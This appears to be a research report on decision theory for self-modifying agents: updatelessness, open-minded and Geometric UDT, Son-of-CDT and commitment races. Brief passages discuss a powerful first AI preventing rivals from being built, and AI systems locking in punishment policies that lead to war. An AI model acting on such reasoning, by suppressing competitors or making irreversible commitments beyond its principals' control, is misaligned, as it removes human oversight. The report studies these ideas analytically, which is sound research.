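An agent can avoid updating on an observation by leaving it out of the calculation. Leaving out a digit of π is harder, because the agent may compute the digit while working out which policy is best. Scott Garrabrant, who has worked on mathematical uncertainty, suggested giving the part of the agent that chooses the policy a fixed limit on computation. That part uses whatever it can work out within the limit, treats the results of harder computations like future observations, and chooses a policy for responding to each possible result.

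The time limit can change what the agent does. Suppose Omega bases counterfactual mugging on a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for the $10 because the digit is even. An agent that fixes its policy after one second doesn't know the digit and assigns even and odd a probability of one half each. It expects a policy of paying to gain it $45 on average, so it pays. An agent that thinks for an hour first computes the digit, finds that paying can only lose it $10, and refuses. The two agents can have the same utility function and the same code except for the time limit. Neither wants the other's limit, because each evaluates the change using what it knew when it fixed its policy.

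Garrabrant then argued that an agent with a limit of this kind is already choosing its successor. A policy for responding to later computations is equivalent to a program that performs those computations and then does what the policy assigns. So an agent that has little computing power now, and chooses a policy for when it has more, is choosing which program to become. That program is the updateless version of the original agent, because it follows a policy fixed before the agent had the harder results. It is also what people mean by the "Son of" that agent. Garrabrant concluded that the two ideas coincide for any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself.

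If Garrabrant is right, the prediction that self-modifying agents become updateless is largely correct, but we can infer little from it about what they will do, because each starting theory has its own updateless version. People usually assume that a UDT agent ranks policies as an evidential agent would, but Garrabrant's argument works just as well for one that ranks them causally. In Retro Blackmail, for example, the causal version still pays. Some readers of Dai's proposal made a similar objection in 2009, complaining that UDT achieves consistency almost by definition and leaves open how to choose the policy.

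Dai, who had proposed something similar in 2011, replied that it is hard to know where to set the limit. With too little computation, the agent's probabilities for mathematical claims may be very noisy, and it could commit to a terrible policy. Demski and colleagues have the same worry about logical induction, a method of assigning such probabilities more accurately as computing time increases. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. In the example with π, an agent that happened to start 99% confident that the digit was even would refuse to pay, for no good reason, and would stick to that policy.

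Early ignorance is sometimes harmless, because a policy can include instructions to think more. In an example from the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would show which is which. Before doing the computation, an updateless agent can adopt the policy of finishing it and then opening the right envelope, or opening neither if there isn't time. But the agent has to recognize, within its limit, when to rely on later results. The one-second agent has a reason not to rely on them when Omega asks about π, because by its early odds, computing the digit first and then doing what looks best would forfeit $45.

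Dai worried that an agent that did too much computation might lose out in bargaining. Agents that never communicate can still bargain in a sense, by working out what the others would do and responding to it. An agent that thinks long enough may discover that another has committed to a very unequal split, and then the best it can do is accept. If it had fixed its policy before finding out, the other agent might have had to take that policy into account. Dai expected this to give every builder a reason to allow its system less early thought than would otherwise be wise, which would start a harmful race to commit first.

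In response, Garrabrant proposed leaving the limit adjustable and trying to prove that an agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if its limit is high enough. He said this would not solve Dai's problem but might help researchers analyze what a solution would look like. Without a solution, the best limit depends on how hard the agent's problems are and whom it will have to bargain with. Builders who judge these factors differently will produce different updateless agents.

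## Can an agent be partly updateless and stay that way?

An agent that chooses its policy using its first prior keeps any mistakes in that prior, while one that updates on everything refuses to pay Omega. Several researchers have looked for a design between the two. LessWrong's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Such an agent would be another possible endpoint if it had no reason to modify itself.

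### Using information and updating on it

Even a completely updateless agent can use what it sees, since its policy can assign different actions to different observations. In a comment on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agrees, but replies that the agent has to decide in advance which actions will depend on which information, and may decide badly. A partly updateless agent can correct such a decision, because some of what it learns changes the prior it uses to rank policies.

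Agents usually have good reason to learn. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. As *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes, the theorem requires that the state of the world not depend on the agent's act, and the guarantee can fail in games. Seeing how a coin landed helps an agent about to bet on it with a bookmaker. In counterfactual mugging, seeing the coin hurts an evidential agent, because the agent then refuses to pay. An agent would like to update in the first situation but not the second, and it may not know which one it will face.

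*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives an example in which never updating looks foolish. Omega tosses a coin once and, based on that toss, asks the agent for $100 every week. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which it would have handed over the $100. Under the agent's prior, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 every week, so an updateless agent pays forever. By week 100 it has paid $10,000 and received nothing, because the coin didn't land the other way.

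The essay describes a rule called Eventual Learning, under which the agent is always updateless but its prior gradually incorporates its older observations. The agent pays Omega until its prior includes the coin toss, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent can keep paying, because the latest toss is not yet in its prior.

Whether this agent is stable depends on when it gets the chance to change. Suppose the toss will enter its prior in week 53, and Omega explains the arrangement before tossing the coin. The agent then expects to forfeit $4,950 for every week in which it later refuses, so it would rewrite itself never to add the toss to its prior. If its first chance to rewrite itself comes in week 60, it expects to lose $100 with each further payment and has no reason to undo the update. In the earlier notation, S(X, t, B) differs from X before the toss and equals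 X in week 60.

An imaginary critic in Demski's essay raises this problem, arguing that any departure from updatelessness gives an agent a reason to modify itself. Demski replies, among other things, that UDT had no stability proof either. That reply became somewhat weaker after Demski and colleagues proved their theorems.

Demski also replied that an agent can expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones without knowing what they will be, much as one person can trust another who is better informed. The critic answers that the agent could then treat those later beliefs as another observation and plan its response to them from the start. That works if the agent can represent all the beliefs it might come to hold, but it may not have room to, since its later self may be at least as complex as it is. Adopting the new beliefs when they arrive could then take less computation than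 planning for them.

### Discovering a new possibility

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that an agent should revise its prior only when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered, which they call awareness growth. Discovering a rule halfway through a board game counts as awareness growth, but seeing an opponent's card doesn't, because the player only learns which of several familiar possibilities is true.

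A closed-minded agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its plan. This is not always possible, since the new rule might forbid its planned move. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows whichever policy consistent with its past actions is best under that prior.

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each either swerves or dares (drives straight on). One driver, Alice, faces a predictor that moves first and foresees her whole policy. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor dares if it foresees that Alice will swerve in response, and swerves if it foresees that she will dare. Alice's best policy against it is to always dare,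 regardless of its move.

A "crazy" predictor dares no matter what Alice's policy is. If Alice assigns this type prior probability p, a policy of always daring is worth −10p. A policy of swerving whenever the predictor dares is worth −1, because both types will then dare. Swerving is therefore better when p is above 1/10.

Now suppose crazy predictors have never occurred to Alice. She plans to dare, sees the predictor dare, and only then thinks of them. A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors before the game began. Ordinary updating can't give her this probability, because it only moves probability among possibilities she already has in mind. The table shows the value of each response for two possible values of this probability.

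| Alice's response to a dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if p = 0.5 | Average if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely, she swerves. If she thinks p should have been 0.05, she dares and crashes, even though she can work out that this predictor must be crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved. A causal or evidential agent that saw the predictor dare would swerve in either case. So open-minded Alice is still updateless about which type she is facing.

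Her choice depends on how she sets the new prior, which Macé and colleagues leave open. If she gives each type the same probability, p is 0.5, but it might be much lower if she considers how often evolution produces drivers who like to crash. Another popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities the same. It doesn't limit p here, because Alice had considered only one type of predictor. Some philosophers reject it as a general rule because a discovery may also be evidence about the old possibilities. So two open-minded agents that follow different rules can respond to the same discovery in opposite ways.

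### Exploiting an open mind

Suppose Alice's revised p would be above 1/10. A normal predictor can foresee that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. So it dares, and Alice gets −1. If she were closed-minded, the predictor would have foreseen that she would dare, so it would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than if it had kept its old plan. They also define an open-minded agent that avoids this by revising its plan unless doing so would make it exploitable. In Chicken, this agent always dares. At p = 0.5 it averages −5, while an ordinary open-minded agent averages −1.

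Compared with daring, swerving gets Alice 1 less against a normal predictor and 9 more against a crazy one. By her revised prior, swerving is therefore better on average when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which means p above 1/10. In that case, no policy is both safe from exploitation and best by the revised prior, because swerving lets normal predictors take advantage of her and daring leads to too many crashes. When p is below 1/10, daring meets both standards. Macé and colleagues think Alice should follow her revised prior and accept that she will sometimes be exploited.

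The late discovery also leaves Alice no worse off than full knowledge would have, which helps their case. If she had known about crazy predictors from the beginning and assigned them the same p, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have dared anyway. This is less reassuring if her opponents can choose what she discovers, because they will tend to show her only the possibilities that make her give way.

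### When would an open-minded agent close its mind?

According to Macé and colleagues, an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. Staying open-minded takes more computation.
2. The agent believes that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse.
3. Others respond differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents. For example, a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

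If none of these conditions holds, an open-minded agent is a fixed point. The first will often hold to some degree, because rebuilding a prior takes effort, though that effort may be small compared with the benefit of a better policy.

The second depends on how far the agent trusts its later self. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson propose that a rational agent should not expect awareness growth to change how it ranks its options. An agent that met this standard would have less reason to fear what it might discover. But a real agent may know that it is easily misled, or that clever opponents will choose what it hears, and might then reasonably prefer to stop listening.

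The third condition can hold in Chicken itself. Before the game, Alice may suspect that a predictor could have some reason to dare regardless of her policy, even if she can't think of one. Let c be the probability she assigns to this. If she closes her mind and always dares, she expects −10c. If she stays open-minded and would swerve after any such discovery, every predictor will dare, and she expects −1. She therefore stays open-minded only if c is above 1/10. If she is sure she has thought of everything but foresees that she might still be talked into swerving, she closes her mind before the game. Open-mindedness is therefore stable here only for an agent that sufficiently doubts its own prior.

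A commenter on Soto's essay defends open-mindedness as a standard even when an agent has a reason to abandon it. If the agent knows of specific ways in which staying open-minded would hurt it, stopping can be the right choice by that same standard. If it knows of none, assuming that staying open-minded does more harm than good would be arbitrary. This may be right about how agents should choose, but an agent that stops being open-minded for this reason is closed-minded from then on.

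### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) suggests another way to combine updatelessness with learning. It starts with an AI system that doesn't know whether people value puppies or rainbows. The odds are even, and the system can find out within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The wrong choice is worth nothing. An updateless system behaves here as if it had updated, because its best policy is to make whatever people turn out to value, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95.

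In the second case, each hypothesis about human values also covers what happens in the other possible world. If people value puppies, they want puppies in the world where people value rainbows just as much as in their own. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". A person could have values like this, for example by caring about puppies in simulations or about puppy-like patterns in a purely mathematical system. The expected values under the original prior are as follows.

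| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people don't value | 0 | 95 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |

In the last column, making rainbows everywhere is worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, the highest figure. An updateless system would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people love puppies.

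Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they reach no agreement, the system does what an updating agent would do, which here means making whatever people turn out to value. Any agreement should improve on this fallback, and the best agreement is the one for which the product of the improvements is largest:

- Geometric UDT: choose the π with the highest product, over all hypotheses h, of (E[U | h, π] − E[U | h, fallback]).

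In the second case, the fallback is worth 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Any change that makes more rainbows makes fewer puppies, so no trade is possible and the system keeps to the fallback. Its expected value is 5 lower than if it made rainbows everywhere, but it never ignores what people turn out to want.

Trade becomes possible if circumstances differ between the worlds. Suppose rainbows were three times as easy to make in the puppy world, and puppies three times as easy to make in the rainbow world. If the system made each in the world where it was easier to make, the rainbow hypothesis would get 300 instead of 100 and the puppy hypothesis 270 instead of 90. The product of the gains would be 200 × 180 = 36,000, which no other policy would exceed.

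This method breaks down if two hypotheses are exact opposites. For example, the set might also include one hypothesis on which people want as many statues as possible and another on which they want as few as possible. A policy that helps one hurts the other, so a change that harms neither gives both a gain of zero. The product is then zero, and the system becomes indifferent between the trade in puppies and rainbows and no trade. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no change can help one without hurting another. Demski expects this to happen often with machine learning, where the set of hypotheses is very broad, and suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes human values. A commenter points out another flaw, which is easier to fix. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule also has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis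 below its fallback.

### Is making only rainbows a mistake?

Another commenter objects that if people care equally about both worlds, there is no point in finding out which world this is, and the system should just make rainbows because they take fewer resources. The commenter suspects that this seems wrong because the example leaves out that people want the system to follow a process they trust for working out what they value. A system built to follow that process would not be averaging over hypotheses.

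Demski agrees that the system should make only rainbows if the even odds best describe what people want. But the odds may instead describe people's uncertainty about values they already have. In that case, Demski argues, people know that Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are.

The numbers don't support this when the alternative is making rainbows everywhere. That policy is worth 200 to people who value rainbows and 0 to people who value puppies, while the bargain is worth 100 and 90 to them, respectively. The bargain protects puppy lovers from a disaster but leaves rainbow lovers with less. Some people would want this protection, but they can't justify it by expected value, which is what UDT maximizes. In an earlier draft of the reply, Demski seems close to accepting that the case for having an AI match people's values assumes that they care mainly about their own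 world. Another commenter would build in that assumption by giving the system the goal of making its own output match the values it observes, instead of spreading those values everywhere.

With the same numbers, Geometric UDT is stable in the first case because the bargain is also the best policy by the original prior, so the system has no reason to change. In the second case, a system that ranks successors by its original prior expects 100 from an ordinary updateless successor and 95 from one that bargains, so it stops bargaining if it can.

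To keep the bargain, the system has to rank successors by a different prior. Demski notes that there is always a prior that makes the bargain optimal, and calls it the "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior the system started with. In this example the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%. Making puppies everywhere, making rainbows everywhere and making whatever people value are then all worth about 94.7, so the system has no reason to switch. Geometric UDT is a fixed point for a system that judges its successors by the fair prior but, in cases like this one, not for a system that uses the honest prior.

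### Is complete updatelessness the only stable form?

Soto calls a decision theory dynamically stable if the ability to make commitments never improves its performance, and is "pretty sure" that only complete updatelessness has this property. A commenter points out that philosophers usually use "dynamic consistency" for the weaker requirement that an agent carry out its plans. A sophisticated agent meets this requirement, but before Omega's coin toss it would still gain by turning itself into an agent that pays.

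The reasoning behind Soto's claim is that if a fact changes an agent's prior, and the agent then departs from the policy it had ranked highest, its earlier self would have expected to do better by committing to that policy. An agent can therefore be sure of never gaining from a commitment only if it never departs from its original policy in a way that matters, whatever problems it meets.

But an agent only needs to be stable in the situations it expects. If it believes that no predictor or copy will ever respond to how it uses some fact, it loses nothing by updating on that fact. Soto accepts that the difficulty may be solvable for particular priors, including ones real systems might have, but thinks no rule works for every prior.

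One commenter proposes that agents update on the results of computations but not on observations. Such agents could think as hard as they liked without regretting it, and would still pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging, but they would refuse to pay when Omega used a digit of π that they had already computed. The commenter accepts this loss, doubts that such problems are common, and says that an agent that expects one could make a commitment, for example by building another agent. An agent of this type is therefore a fixed point only if it doesn't expect to meet such problems. Soto replies that bargaining can have the same structure as the π problem, and that the line between computation and observation is not sharp.

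An agent can also be partly updateless in many ways. If there are three facts, it can ignore any of eight combinations of them, and each further fact doubles the number. An agent that ignores only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second. Open-mindedness varies in the same way, because agents can disagree about what counts as awareness growth. The more broadly an agent defines it, the more often the agent revises its prior, and with a broad enough definition it behaves much like one that updates.

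Soto doubts that real agents will be completely updateless. People, for instance, seem to have rules of thumb that selection has favored, and no complete prior from which to choose a policy for everything. Soto thinks a better model is an agent in which a small, slower-learning part chooses policies for a larger part. The small part might conclude that paying Omega is right, and the agent would then pay for a long time, until the small part revised that conclusion. This arrangement resembles Eventual Learning and is unstable for the same reason.

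A partly updateless agent might never correct its instability. To do so, it would have to notice the problem, work out a policy for its whole future, and trust its present beliefs enough to prefer that policy to whatever it would decide later. Soto thinks this trust would often be misplaced, since a completely updateless agent can never recover from bad early beliefs. So an agent that doubts its own beliefs or cannot plan that far ahead could plausibly stay partly updateless, even though partial updatelessness fails Soto's test of stability.

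An agent that did correct the instability would permanently adopt whichever policy it ranked highest at the time. In the example of Omega's weekly visits, an agent that corrected it before the coin toss would pay $100 a week forever, and one that waited until week 60 would never pay again.

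## How much does the endpoint depend on what the agent expects to meet?

The B in S(X, t, B) stands for the agent's beliefs about the situations it will face. Two agents can start with the same theory, gain the power to rewrite themselves at the same moment, and still build different successors because they expect different problems.

### A choice among three successors

The following example was invented for this report. An agent that can rewrite itself expects to face Newcomb's problem once, with the usual payoffs and a perfect predictor. With probability p, the predictor will examine the rewritten agent. Otherwise, the predictor has already examined the original code and worked out from it what the rewritten agent will do. Before it chooses, the rewritten agent will know which case it is in.

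The agent can keep following CDT. It can install Son-of-CDT's cutoff rule, which takes one box only if the prediction came after the change. Or it can install a rule that always takes one box, as an FDT agent would.

Let m be the probability that the million is in the box if the prediction came before the change.

| Successor | Prediction after the change | Prediction before the change |
|---|---|---|
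| Unmodified CDT | $1,000 | $1,000,000 × m + $1,000 |
| Cutoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × m + $1,000 |
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × m |

A causal agent uses the same m in every row, because the successor it installs now cannot change an earlier prediction. The cutoff successor therefore beats unmodified CDT by p × $999,000 and the one-boxer by (1 − p) × $1,000. An evidential agent's m can depend on the successor. If the early prediction always matches the successor the agent builds, m is one for the one-boxer and zero for the other two, so the one-boxer beats the cutoff successor by (1 − p) × $999,000.

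| p | Causal agent: lead of cutoff over unmodified CDT | Causal agent: lead of cutoff over one-boxer | Evidential agent: lead of one-boxer over cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| 0.5 | $499,500 | $500 | $499,500 |
| 0.99 | $989,010 | $10 | $9,990 |
| 1 | $999,000 | $0 | $0 |

At p = 0.99, a causal agent has a very strong reason to change itself, but the cutoff is worth only $10 more to it than the simpler rule. To use the cutoff, the successor has to find out when each predictor got her information, and according to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents it creates must treat the same moment as special. If building and checking all this costs more than $10 extra, the causal agent installs the one-boxer instead. At p = 1, the two successors are worth the same, so any extra cost leads the agent to choose the one-boxer.

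Suppose the cutoff costs an extra $50, and two causal programs are identical except for their estimates of p. The first estimates 0.99 and installs the one-boxer. The second estimates 0.9, expects the cutoff to be worth $100, and installs the cutoff. If the predictor examined the original code of both, the first program gets $1,000,000 and the second gets $1,000. If the first program's new rule is FDT, neither would switch afterwards, because the first calculates that two-boxing in this case would cost it $999,000, and the second calculates that one-boxing would cost it $1,000.

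This gives some support to convergence, because a causal agent may end up acting like a functional one just to save money. But the saving has to exceed everything the agent expects to lose by acting that way. If it expects a thousand such problems, the cutoff's lead at p = 0.99 grows from $10 to $10,000. Retro Blackmail makes a full switch to FDT look much worse. A causal agent that is sure the researcher has already predicted payment counts refusing as a loss of $50 million, so even a 1% chance of facing this situation adds $500,000 to the expected cost of switching.

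A successor that cannot tell whether the prediction came before or after the change has to respond the same way in both cases. One-boxing is then better by the causal standard whenever there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the prediction came after the change. So in Newcomb's problem, Son-of-CDT will usually act like an FDT agent unless it has good records of who examined its parent and when.

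### When payoffs depend on the code itself

The example is a fair problem because the predictor responds only to what the successor will do. In unfair problems, almost any successor could be the best one. Suppose someone pays $1,000,000 to every agent whose code picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. The payment is for the method, so an agent that picks the same option for another reason earns nothing. A causal agent would switch to choosing alphabetically if the $1,000,000 were more than it would lose by choosing that way from then on, and so would an evidential or a functional agent.

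The new agent might not keep its method. It keeps the method if the options are "keep" and "replace", but changes it if they are "change" and "keep".

A mild version of this happened in a tournament around 2014 between programs that could read each other's code, which Caspar Oesterheld recalls in episode *49* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. Many of the programs checked only whether the opponent's text contained a particular word. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winner included such words and defected anyway. An agent entering that tournament would have had a reason to change its text but not how it decides. Rewards for a particular decision theory can have the same weakness if the agents giving them can't tell a real follower from an imitation.

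Unfair rewards also make it harder to argue for a theory from its winnings. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that evidential agents' greater winnings in Newcomb's problem don't vindicate their theory, because this success doesn't generalize to other environments. The same caution applies to predicting the endpoint, because an agent that picks the successor with the highest expected winnings picks one suited to the environment it expects.

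### Is Son-of-CDT a single algorithm?

In the 2018 discussion about exploiting the descendants of causal agents, Michael Cohen concluded that Son-of-CDT "could be literally anything", because what a causal agent builds depends on the adversaries it expects. But Eliezer Yudkowsky said that causal agents should build one particular algorithm "in a pretty convergent way".

A fairness assumption answers part of this question. If payoffs depend only on what an agent does or would do, a causal agent has no reason to care about its successor's code beyond the policy it carries out. Whatever the agent expects to meet, it should then want the policy with the highest E_T[U | do_T(π)], as Yudkowsky says. Demski and colleagues' Policy Fairness is an assumption of this kind. Without one, the agent has to compare whole programs, including how others will react to each program's text or ancestry, and there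 may be no general description of the best program.

But E_T stands for what the agent believes at the cutoff, and fairness doesn't restrict those beliefs. Consider the game of Chicken from the discussion of open-minded updatelessness, in which a player loses 10 in a crash and 1 by swerving while the other dares. Suppose a causal agent thinks 5% of its future opponents will dare whatever it does, and the rest will foresee its policy and swerve. It installs a policy of always daring. If it instead thinks 50% will dare whatever it does, it installs a policy of swerving when the other dares. Both agents follow Yudkowsky's formula, but they permanently differ in how they respond to an opponent who dares.

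Fairness doesn't break ties either. If a causal agent is certain that every prediction will come after its change, it rates the cutoff successor and the one-boxer equally, although the two would act differently if a prediction had in fact come before the change.

Cohen also argued that a sufficiently powerful first system would prevent anything able to challenge it from being built. The dispute would then matter less in practice, because the system's successor might never have to bargain with a rival superintelligence. But this depends on another forecast, that one system will get far enough ahead to prevent all the others.

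### Racing to commit

Agents that will meet other agents have a reason to fix their policies before they know much. Daniel Kokotajlo described this in *The Commitment Races problem* (August 2019) for "consequentialists", defined narrowly as agents that look only at the expected consequences of their options and don't care how those options arose. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, even one made only because the other agent expected it to. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other will then swerve.

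As in the harmful race that Dai feared, committing "first" here means committing before working out what the other agent will do, not committing earlier by the clock. Becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once, so the same pressure applies there.

Agents that commit without knowing about each other can get stuck with incompatible policies. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other sets the limit by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

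The two standards can conflict. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, neither gets anything without an agreement, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which comes to $66.67 for A and $33.33 for B. If A has committed to the second standard and B to the first, their claims add up to $116.67. Each sees the other as demanding more than its fair share, although economists take both rules seriously.

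Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may not avoid this by foreseeing it and committing to something more sensible, because each gains by committing sooner, even though all would gain by learning more before anyone commits. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but an AI system can make a lifelong commitment just by editing its code, and may find it easier to prove that it has done so. Kokotajlo also recalls resolving to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and later being glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

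Yudkowsky thinks such races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. In the ultimatum game, he would reject an excessive demand just often enough to make it slightly less profitable than a fair one, so the proposer gains nothing by making the demand earlier. Kokotajlo agrees that agents worth calling rational will probably respond in some similar way, but is less confident that the first systems people build will. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, doubts that anyone knows how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory.

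The answer also assumes that the other side responds to incentives. An agent that committed to demanding $6 of the $10 because it expected everyone to yield will not lower its demand when it meets someone who doesn't. Kokotajlo has since made the related point that committing to an aggressive policy looks attractive if most of the agents one will meet would give in, and wasteful or dangerous if many have defences against bullying. So a race starts only if the agents' early beliefs favour it.

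*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that an agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might serve the much narrower purpose of keeping two slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into a disaster.

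### Being held to a poor prior

Winning a race can itself hurt an agent whose early beliefs were wrong. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto argues that an agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond well to situations it didn't foresee, but others can exploit that dependence. An agent that didn't let its actions depend on what it learns would keep its bargaining power but couldn't correct its mistakes.

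The Chicken payoffs show how large the loss can be. The agent that puts the share of stubborn opponents at 5% commits to always daring, and expects to lose 0.5 per game. If the true share is 50%, it loses 5 per game. It can discover this after a few dozen games, but its fixed prior still gives it no reason to stop. Open-minded updatelessness wouldn't help, because the agent had thought of stubborn opponents from the start and only misjudged how common they were.

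An agent could avoid the trade-off if it knew exactly when each piece of information would help. Soto imagines that the only use for a certain digit of π is to answer a question on a television quiz. The agent could commit to computing the digit on the show and then forgetting it, so it would stay uncertain about the digit for every other purpose. Real agents rarely know this much about the future.

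A commenter objected that an updateless agent can adopt a policy of updating wherever that works better. Soto replies that the agent has to judge this by its prior, which probably covers far too little to justify a permanent commitment. Another commenter doubted that updateless agents could race to commit, because an agent that calculates its decision is only finding out what it was always going to do. Soto answers that neither agent knows the result while it is still thinking, so an agent has a reason to stop thinking early if it believes that settling on aggression now makes the other more likely to yield.

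A third reply is that commitments of this kind help only against someone who can predict the agent's behaviour better than chance, and an agent can make itself hard to predict, for example by using quantum randomness. An agent that expects only weak predictors therefore has less reason to become updateless.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be clever enough to coordinate. Soto thinks this assumes the problem has a fixed difficulty, like beating a human at Go. It may be more like beating a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves. More capable agents find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share for themselves.

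Competition might favour either kind of agent. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximize their expected wealth. If a gambler wins an even-money bet 60% of the time, staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth after ten rounds, about 6.2 times the starting sum, but leaves the gambler with nothing in more than 99% of cases. If the gambler stakes a fifth each time, expected wealth is only 1.5 times the starting sum, but there is no risk of ruin. Updating agents might outlast updateless ones for similar reasons. But others might exploit the updating agents until they have little left.

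Soto therefore finds it conceivable that a superintelligence's decision theory is mostly "up for grabs", so that different training or a different history could produce a different one. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences will settle on one level of updatelessness, or that they will coordinate easily. These are judgments rather than results, but they fit the examples above, in which moderate differences in early beliefs produce opposite permanent policies. Soto also suggests that people could use this sensitivity to prevent a mistake. If they saw a young system about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it things already known to be safe to learn.

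### Agents that make mistakes

So far, each agent has correctly worked out which successor its own standard favours. Everitt and colleagues also assumed this when they proved that being able to self-modify does not harm a perfectly rational agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but lets the agent be imperfect.

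In their model, the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so the most it can expect from any point onward is 1/(1 − γ). An ε-optimizer is an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best one available. If such an agent can rewrite itself, the policy it is running at step t can fall short of its original policy, on average, by as much as:

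min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The bound grows exponentially until it allows the agent to lose everything there was to gain, because the agent discounts the future. Viewed from the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ. When the agent makes its first choice, it can ignore any loss that counts for less than ε, and even a very large loss counts for less than that if it is distant enough.

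For example, let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.1, so that the future is worth at most 10. Suppose a program earns 1 at each of the first 44 steps, installing a slightly different policy each time, and then earns nothing forever. Judged from the first step, the loss is less than 0.1, so an ε-optimizer might choose this program. Judged from step 45, the loss is the full 10. An agent that cares only about discounted value as judged from the first step loses almost nothing. The result is more worrying if the agent's designers care about the long run and added discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

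Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, its losses do not grow over time. If γ is 0.9 and the error is at most 0.01 per step, the agent loses at most 0.2 from any step onward, whether or not it can rewrite itself. Similar limits hold for inaccurate beliefs and for discounting too steeply. The error doesn't compound because such an agent never installs a successor that looks worse by its own almost correct standard.

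These are worst cases, and the model has no human overseers to correct the agent. It also keeps Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the agent's beliefs do not depend on which policies it has installed, which rules out predictors and copies. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to a choice between decision theories, but a tolerance for small losses matters there too. At p = 0.99, a causal agent that can overlook a difference of $10 might install either the cutoff successor or the one-boxer, even if both cost the same to build. An evidential agent would have to overlook $9,990 to make the corresponding mistake. If the successor is equally careless, it may change again later, even when staying as it is would be better by its own theory.

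## Would better philosophical reasoning bring the endpoints together?

The agents described so far change their decision theory only when their current theory recommends it. People usually give up a decision theory because an argument or example convinces them that it is mistaken. For example, some people reject CDT after thinking about the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, without first checking whether CDT recommends abandoning it. If capable agents can change their minds this way, they might come to agree on a decision theory even though the successors they would otherwise build would not.

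### Choosing a successor and changing one's mind

An agent that chooses a successor ranks the candidates by its present decision theory, so the successor it picks keeps that theory's standard. If the agent instead changes its mind about the theory, it stops using that standard. The theorems of Demski and colleagues, and the argument that Son-of-CDT has no reason to change again, are about choosing successors, so they don't settle whether an argument could change the agent's mind.

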